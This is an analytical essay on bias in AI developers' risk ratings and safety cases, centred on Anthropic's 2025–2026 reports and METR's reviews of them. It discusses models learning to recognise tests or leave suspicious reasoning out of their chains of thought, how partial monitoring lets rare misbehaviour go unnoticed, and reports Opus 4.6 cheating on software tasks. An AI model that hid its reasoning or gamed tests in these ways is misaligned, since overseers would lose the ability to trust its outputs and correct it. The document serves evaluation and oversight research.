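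It is hard to learn whether a model has actually crossed a capability threshold. The threshold concerns what the model would enable people to do, so the best evidence would come from a trial like Active Site's, using a version of the model without safeguards. Real use provides less evidence, because a judgment that the model has crossed the threshold leads to safeguards that prevent the predicted misuse. As in red-teaming, failed attempts seldom overturn that judgment, though a single success can overturn a judgment that the model has not crossed the threshold.

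Developers also issue few verdicts, and some depend on others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 relies on the finding that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. If the verdict on the stronger model was too optimistic, the verdict on Opus 4.8 may repeat the error. A scorer should therefore not count them as two independent judgments.

### Too little effort, or too much credit

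Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. When developers do too little of it, the model looks weaker than it is, and a finding that it is below the threshold is too optimistic. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts and the developer's threshold is 50%. A test that allows one attempt puts the model below the threshold, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer will succeed 89% of the time.

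Anthropic made this kind of mistake when some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. It acknowledged the omission in an October 2024 entry in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), but thought the risk of a large underestimate was low.

Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one virology task, lower than two earlier models, which scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave shorter answers and often skipped small steps that earned marks, and did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability. A strict rule based on that task alone would have cleared the newest model after flagging the two older ones.

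Tests can also overstate how useful a model is in practice, in which case a verdict that it has crossed the threshold is too pessimistic. In Active Site's trial, beginners gained less from AI than most forecasters had expected given the models' high test scores. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive scores for this reason. It knows the gap between tests and real work best from software engineering but believes the gap exists in biology too, which itself assumes that findings transfer from one field to the other. Brent and McKelvey (2025) warn of the opposite error in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, where they argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they count on attackers lacking tacit knowledge.

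Anthropic's second reason for marking scores down is that, in its experience, getting the best scientific work out of a model takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts. This is a good reason to doubt that a beginner could get such results, but a weaker reason to doubt that a well-funded group could, since it could hire people with those skills.

One of Anthropic's exercises tested six teams of that kind, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Three teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams in both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

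Anthropic called this result the strongest single sign that the model might have crossed its threshold for novel weapons. But if generalist and specialist teams had been equally good, generalists would still have had a 20% chance of taking the top two places. All six teams used AI, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

### A threshold that moved

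Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The model rarely had original ideas and often carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. Anthropic also thought that without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Until May 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" such people. The new version covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. A model meets it only if a well-resourced team could use the model for an entire project that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Mythos 5 appears to meet the old description but, in Anthropic's judgment, not the new one. As The Next Web noted, the company also said in its August risk report that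 its models might give attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold.

Anthropic said it had changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". In its system card for Opus 4.8, it called the change a clarification of what the threshold had always meant, and said the arguments for clearing earlier models would also work under the new wording. That may be true, but it does not settle how the old wording would have applied to Mythos 5, which came out two weeks after the change.

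Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and objects that it counts specialist expertise as the only obstacle. It does require more of the model, but it also covers less destructive weapons. In February, Anthropic described the danger as weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current policy includes weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's.

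Moving a threshold can change an assessor's apparent bias. Suppose ten models have abilities from 1 to 10, and those at 6 or above cross the threshold. One assessor flags models 6 to 10 and is right every time. Another flags only models 8 to 10 and is too optimistic about models 6 and 7. If the company later raises the threshold to 8 and a scorer applies it to the old verdicts, the first assessor seems to have raised two false alarms and the second seems perfect. A scorer should therefore grade each verdict by the threshold in force at the time, and grade new models by both the old and new thresholds.

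The threshold for automated research has moved too. One way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its earlier rate, probably because of AI's own contribution. In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a constant rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its former pace, but AI kept it at the former pace. Someone who had predicted that AI would double the pace of progress would be right, but a scorer who checked only whether Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed would mark the prediction wrong. Anthropic excludes a constant rate because it wants the threshold to capture the start of progress that feeds on itself, and a constant rate may just continue. It admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

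Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, because otherwise they could never risk writing a strict one. He wants much stronger reasons for a change when a pending event prompts it. He also expects companies to add safeguards to a model that is obviously risky, even if it has not technically crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, adding filters that restrict advanced help with biology despite its negative verdict on novel weapons. It would therefore be a mistake to take that verdict as a sign that the company saw little danger.

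### Sixteen answers about automated research

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In signal detection terms, *d*′ falls towards zero, and the verdict depends almost entirely on the assessor's cut-off. Assessors will raise false alarms if they treat a high score as proof of a crossing, and will miss real crossings if they dismiss it because the test is too easy.

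Anthropic faced this problem in its February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk from automated research "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of tests. On another it scored 0.613, just above the company's cutoff of 0.6, so that test could no longer rule out equivalence with an entry-level researcher, though it did not prove it. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out its earlier threshold for automated research required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

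The problem grew worse as the models improved. Axios reports that by August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. The remaining measures gave different results for an unreleased system called Model 2. It was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index of ability, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

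In February, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found several flaws in the survey. The last column of the table shows which way each flaw could distort the result.

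| Feature of the survey | Possible effect on the apparent risk |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "<50% chance" | Hides differences between 0% and 50% |
| The introduction said that the answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out | Lower |
| A heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" | Lower |
| Only staff whose answers implied a higher risk got follow-up questions | Lower |
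| Only 16 people took part | More noise, in either direction |
| People misjudge how AI affects their work | Unclear |

The coarse scale was among the most serious flaws. The result would have been the same whether all 16 people privately put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%, so a unanimous "under 50%" is little support for a "very low" risk.

Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. These explanations may be true, but some of the other 11 may also have misread the question or changed their minds, and nobody contacted them. Checking only the worrying answers can correct errors that overstate the model's capability, but not errors that understate it. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong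 pressure on the five, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic counted this person among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. The correct count was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

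METR's doubts about self-assessment came partly from its own productivity trials. In the first trial, programmers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would overestimate the model's ability to replace a researcher, which would counteract the errors that made the risk look lower. The survey contains no question with a known answer, so nobody can tell which effect was larger.

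A better survey would still have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence. It also pointed out that AI could speed up progress dangerously before it replaced every researcher, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

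METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had largely automated any field where that would be dangerous. METR would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The survey's flaws are therefore good evidence that the process leaned towards optimism, but they do not show that the risk rating was too low.

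METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an extra answer option such as "very unlikely (under 1%)". It also suggested letting staff give any percentage, which would help an investigator measure bias more than the other changes would. If later tests showed whether the model could do the job, the investigator could score each person's belief separately from the company's decision.

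## Reviewed and revised safety cases and risk reports

Anthropic's survey of 16 staff was one piece of evidence in a much longer argument. A developer combines threshold verdicts, red-team results and incident records into a safety case or risk report, and rates the overall risk in a phrase such as "very low". Bias can enter here even if all the evidence is accurate, because people choose the evidence, list the hazards and word the conclusion.

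### Arguing for a conclusion

Other industries have written safety cases for decades, and the failure of one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, has shaped the debate about them. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely touched a hot air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, the Nimrod Review. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

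In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret unclear evidence as a sign of safety. She wanted them to try to show that the system is dangerous instead, since they are more likely to learn something new that way.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of a sound method. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming the system was safe. Safety-case specialists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask writers to record reasons for doubting each claim and then answer them. Defenders add that engineers who write nothing down are just as prone to confirmation bias, and that a written argument lets an outsider find the weak step. This last point is convincing only if outsiders read the argument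 and know enough to challenge it.

Anthropic also prefers the word "risk", for a different reason. Bowman and colleagues called their 2025 document a risk report because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it fell below a preset threshold. Authors with no threshold to meet have less reason to lean towards concluding that a model is safe, although these authors worked for a company that was already selling the model.

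An author can also leave a hazard off the list. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic examined eight pathways by which a model could commit sabotage, which means using its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Mowshowitz, writing about the August version of the argument, objects that Anthropic had thought about these eight dangers in advance, so its answers to them provide little evidence about a danger that nobody foresaw. Students and mechanics made the same kind of mistake when they gave too little weight to "all other problems" in a fault tree with missing branches.

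*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes safety measures on which the new model did worse than before, such as resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its input. Anthropic disclosed these declines but placed them beneath a reassuring headline, and the researchers consider this the clearest sign that the presentation was rosier than the evidence. They found a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

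Part of Anthropic's argument resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod's thirty years of flight. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that people had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and that the new model was similar. Unlike the Nimrod's assessors, Anthropic stated that this reasoning works only when there is an earlier model with similar training and not much less ability. In April 2026 the company gave the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because that model was a larger advance in ability.

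Bias is harder to detect when risks are rated in words. Mowshowitz sees no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium", and would be inclined to call the August misalignment risk medium. Numerical estimates are easier to dispute. For novel weapons, he reports, Anthropic put the chance that a given group would attempt to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance of use after success at 5% to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the risk would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of estimates that Mowshowitz quotes. He thinks the chance of use is far too low, especially if accidental release counts, and anyone who agrees can substitute a higher figure and recalculate.

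### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small number in a safety argument raises a further problem. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained it in 2010, in a paper prompted partly by fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had argued that the risk was minute. But such a figure is the risk if the argument is sound, and the total risk also includes the case in which it is flawed:

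P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the argument is sound. Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, and one in a thousand arguments of that quality has a serious flaw. The total risk then depends on how dangerous the technology would be if the argument were flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk | Total compared with the claim |
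|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in a billion | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times |

In the last two rows, the total would stay almost the same even if the physicists improved their calculation and got one in a trillion instead of one in a billion. To lower the total, they would have to make a flaw less likely, for example by finding a second argument that rests on different premises.

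A review that checks only the arithmetic can miss a false premise. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a yield of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the yield.

However, a flawed argument does not make a catastrophe likely, as the table's first row shows. The reader has to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed, and for AI nobody can look up that risk or the original one. The formula also applies to arguments that the risk is high. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% when an argument is sound and 5% when it is flawed, and there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, the total risk is 64.5%. A reader who ignores possible flaws will therefore usually underestimate risks argued to be tiny and overestimate those argued to be near certain.

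The science behind AI risk reports is much less settled than physics. Suppose a developer's argument implies a risk of 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 0.11%, eleven times the developer's figure. If an outside reviewer who would catch half of all serious flaws finds none, the chance of a flaw falls to 5.3% and the total risk to about 0.06%. The review is worth having, but the total risk is still six times the developer's figure.

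### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR has now reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments in this way. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. (In its summary METR wrote only "low", so even careful reviewers use these words loosely.)

METR's main doubt concerned Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. If the claim is true, a model with dangerous goals would probably have revealed them in tests or monitored use. But METR thought some of the reasoning needed to hide such goals might not be complex. A model could learn to recognise a test, or to omit suspicious thoughts from its written reasoning, without working anything out in writing. METR therefore wrote that Anthropic's reassuring conclusions about the model's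 tendencies and the reliability of monitoring "may be overconfident", which would be a bias towards optimism.

METR also thought Anthropic might have overstated what its auditing games had proved. The auditors had found hidden behaviours that were broad, common and easy to trigger, which is weak evidence that they would find a subtle one.

METR's doubts had grown by its March 2026 review of Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. Those tests had missed some minor misbehavior by Opus 4.6, so they might have missed other things too. METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's software tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although the test conditions differed.

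METR also saw little evidence that set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The main evidence was the staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch new dangerous abilities reliably. It asked for falsifiable predictions about long tasks. It also recommended monitoring close to 100% of Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) use, instead of 10%. If a monitor sees one session in ten and recognises all misbehaviour in it, a model that misbehaves in one session has a 90% chance of escaping notice, compared with 12% for a model that misbehaves in 20. Low coverage therefore matters most for rare, decisive acts.

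In both reviews, METR accepted the rating but criticised the argument for it. Its confidence came partly from evidence outside the argument, including weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. Most of its criticisms concerned reasoning that made the model look safer than the evidence justified. This is some evidence that Anthropic's arguments were optimistic, but it is weaker than it seems because safety reviewers look for unjustified reassurance. METR also learned of one error that made the model look more dangerous. Anthropic told it privately that an experiment on hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at hiding such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

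The reviews also changed the documents. METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of its 2025 review, but 9 minor and 3 significant issues in the final one. In 2026 Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop six minor issues and two significant ones. To measure a company's unaided judgment, an investigator should therefore score the draft that the reviewer first saw. For a similar reason, METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the original February version of the Opus 4.6 report.

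### What the reviewers could not check

METR depended on Anthropic for most of the private evidence. In 2025 it asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account was broadly consistent with those answers. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training.

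In one of its answers, Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found the problem by reading the original answer alone.

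METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic read both reviews before publication. In 2025 the two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check only for confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. In 2026 Anthropic could veto publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and says nothing else changed. METR could also say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it wasn't published. In future, METR wants the company to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

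Under these arrangements, a reviewer who needs a company's cooperation next time has a reason to stay on good terms with it. This does not show that METR softened its conclusions, but readers cannot measure the incentive's effect. METR's agreement is also not fully independent, because METR relied partly on Anthropic's own tests.

### Testing for bias in revisions

Outsiders can also check for bias without private access by looking at a company's later revisions. As with forecasts of AI progress, repeated revisions in the same direction suggest bias, because a rational forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold tomorrow.

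For rare harms, the test needs care. Suppose an assessor puts a risk at 0.1% and plans to search for gaps in the safeguards. She gives herself a 2% chance of finding a gap that would raise her estimate to 1%. If she finds nothing, her estimate should fall to 0.082%, because

0.02 × 1% + 0.98 × 0.082% = 0.1%

If 100 assessors were in her position, about 98 would lower their estimates by a fifth and two would raise theirs tenfold. All of them would be reasoning correctly. But on a verbal scale, the 98 would still say "very low", while the other two might switch to "low". An outsider would see only the increases and wrongly suspect that the original estimates were optimistic.

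A better test uses the size of the increase. A rational forecaster should assign at most a 1 in *k* chance to her estimate ever reaching *k* times its starting value. At most about ten out of 100 unrelated estimates of 0.1% should therefore ever rise to 1%. If 30 did, the original estimates were probably too low.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) developed a related test based on how much an estimate moves. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose an assessor goes from 10% to 40% and back, twice. Her movement is 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, but her uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.09. At the start, she should have expected a total movement of at most 0.09, even if she expected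 to learn the answer for certain. One forecaster could move this much by chance, but if many do, they are overreacting to news.

Both tests require the question to stay the same. Forecasters who revise their predicted date for a technological milestone are usually answering the same question each time, but a company that rates "the risk from our models" every few months is not, because the models change. If the rating is higher in August than in February, the February rating may have been too low, or the August models may be more dangerous. To find a bias, an investigator needs the company to rate the risk from its February models again, using what it has learned since.

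Anthropic's estimates of how far training had affected its models' written reasoning come closer to answering a fixed question. After METR's inquiry in 2025, the company kept finding ways this reasoning had leaked into the calculation of rewards. In August 2026 it estimated that the leak had affected 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz quotes its admission that it had previously believed almost all the sources were gone, "only to discover additional sources". After a few such discoveries, the company should have expected more and allowed for them. This is better evidence of bias than any single rating, although it concerns a technical fault and not the chance of a catastrophe.

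### Anthropic's ratings from October 2025 to August 2026

The table shows how Anthropic's ratings changed. The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covered only misalignment.

| Published | Main models | Misalignment or sabotage | Automated research | Chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Not rated | Not rated |
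| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very low | Known types: very low but not negligible. Novel types: low, with substantial uncertainty |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not rated | Not rated |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Low | Low but not negligible. February's "very low" corrected to low |

Every change in the table is an increase, but only the correction in the last cell gives a second rating of the same risk at the same date. That correction followed the discovery of a gap in Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to and rate the company's models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and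 produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

The gap already existed when Anthropic published its February report, which the company has since written "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Both ratings therefore cover the same models on the same date, and only Anthropic's knowledge changed. By the company's later judgment, the February rating was too optimistic. The cause was a hazard missing from the list, as Leveson's critique would predict.

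Nobody appears to have used the gap to cause harm. Anthropic had a model scan every message people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. With a sample of only 30, there could still be up to about 35 concerning conversations among the 378, and the scan may have missed others. But Anthropic's view that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk seems reasonable.

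"Very low" understated the risk even if nothing went wrong, just as a house with an unlocked door is at risk on nights when no burglar comes. The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that similar, undiscovered problems existed. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the discovery raised the probability that the safety argument was flawed.

This one correction shows that one rating was too optimistic, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic's ratings are biased in general. Suppose "low" means ten times the risk of "very low", which Anthropic has not said. A rational assessor could then have up to a 10% chance of raising any one rating tenfold. With four independent ratings in February, the chance that at least one would rise that far could be as high as 34%.

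### Why the misalignment increase is harder to read

The increase in the misalignment rating attracted more attention, but several things changed at once. Mythos 5 and Model 2 were more capable than Opus 4.6, and people inside the company relied on them heavily. Axios reports that Anthropic cited the summer's cybersecurity incidents. One of the intrusions involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, so some of the new evidence is relevant to February's rating. Most of it, however, concerns later models.

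Anthropic also narrowed its definition of the risk. In February the definition included innocent mistakes that models might make in high-stakes settings, but by April it excluded "honest mistakes". A narrower definition should lower the rating, all else equal, so the increase from February to August may understate how much Anthropic's view of the remaining risks changed.

It is also unclear whether the company's belief changed by a whole step. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. It may have been allowing for flaws in its own reasoning, as Ord and colleagues recommend, or it may have wanted to be cautious. If it wanted to be cautious, the new rating is partly a decision, like that of Diaz, who accurately estimates a risk at 2% and still advises against release.

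Mowshowitz found an inconsistency in this explanation. In one part of the August argument, the company rates the risk from engineered misalignment, in which somebody deliberately gives a model bad goals, as "low". That risk is part of the total, so he thinks the company's own claims require an overall rating of at least "low". His objection tests only whether those claims are consistent, so it can show that "very low" would have been wrong in August, but not what the rating should have been in February.

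Anthropic could settle part of this by re-rating Opus 4.6's misalignment risk as of February, using the current definition and everything it has learned since. If the new rating were "low", this case would be as clear-cut as the one about the filters.

### The evidence that candid companies supply

Anthropic also had a copy of Mythos 5, a Claude model, review the August report. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model first noted its conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful.

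Claude then made three criticisms, which The Next Web summarises. The first was that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and some tests had leaked into the training data. The second was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about the models' behaviour, and the third was that the company could have published a more abstract account of it. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

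The criticisms suggest that the report was too optimistic, but a reviewer asked to look for omissions will mostly find missing bad news. Mythos 5 had wider access to internal records than METR has described having, but was much less independent. It may share blind spots with the models it was assessing and with the Claude models that Anthropic uses to monitor them. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers over the company, could have required an outside review of the report but had not done so.

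Claude's review also revealed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating. The published rating of "low" does not show this disagreement. If each had written down a probability, readers could have seen how far apart they were, and an investigator could later have checked whether the optimists or the pessimists had the better record.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which disclosed the filtering gap, the leaks into training and the correction to its February rating. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic improved modestly, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. He adds that his opinion would change if the published failures were only a small fraction of the total.

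Suppose two companies have each published 20 risk ratings, six of which were too low. One re-examines all its ratings, finds half of the errors and publishes three corrections. The other never re-examines its ratings and publishes none. Counting corrections would make the first company seem more biased and discourage other companies from checking their ratings. A fairer comparison would require every developer to re-rate its earlier risks numerically on a fixed schedule and publish the results even when they had not changed. The results would then show the small decreases that verbal ratings hide, as well as the occasional large increase.
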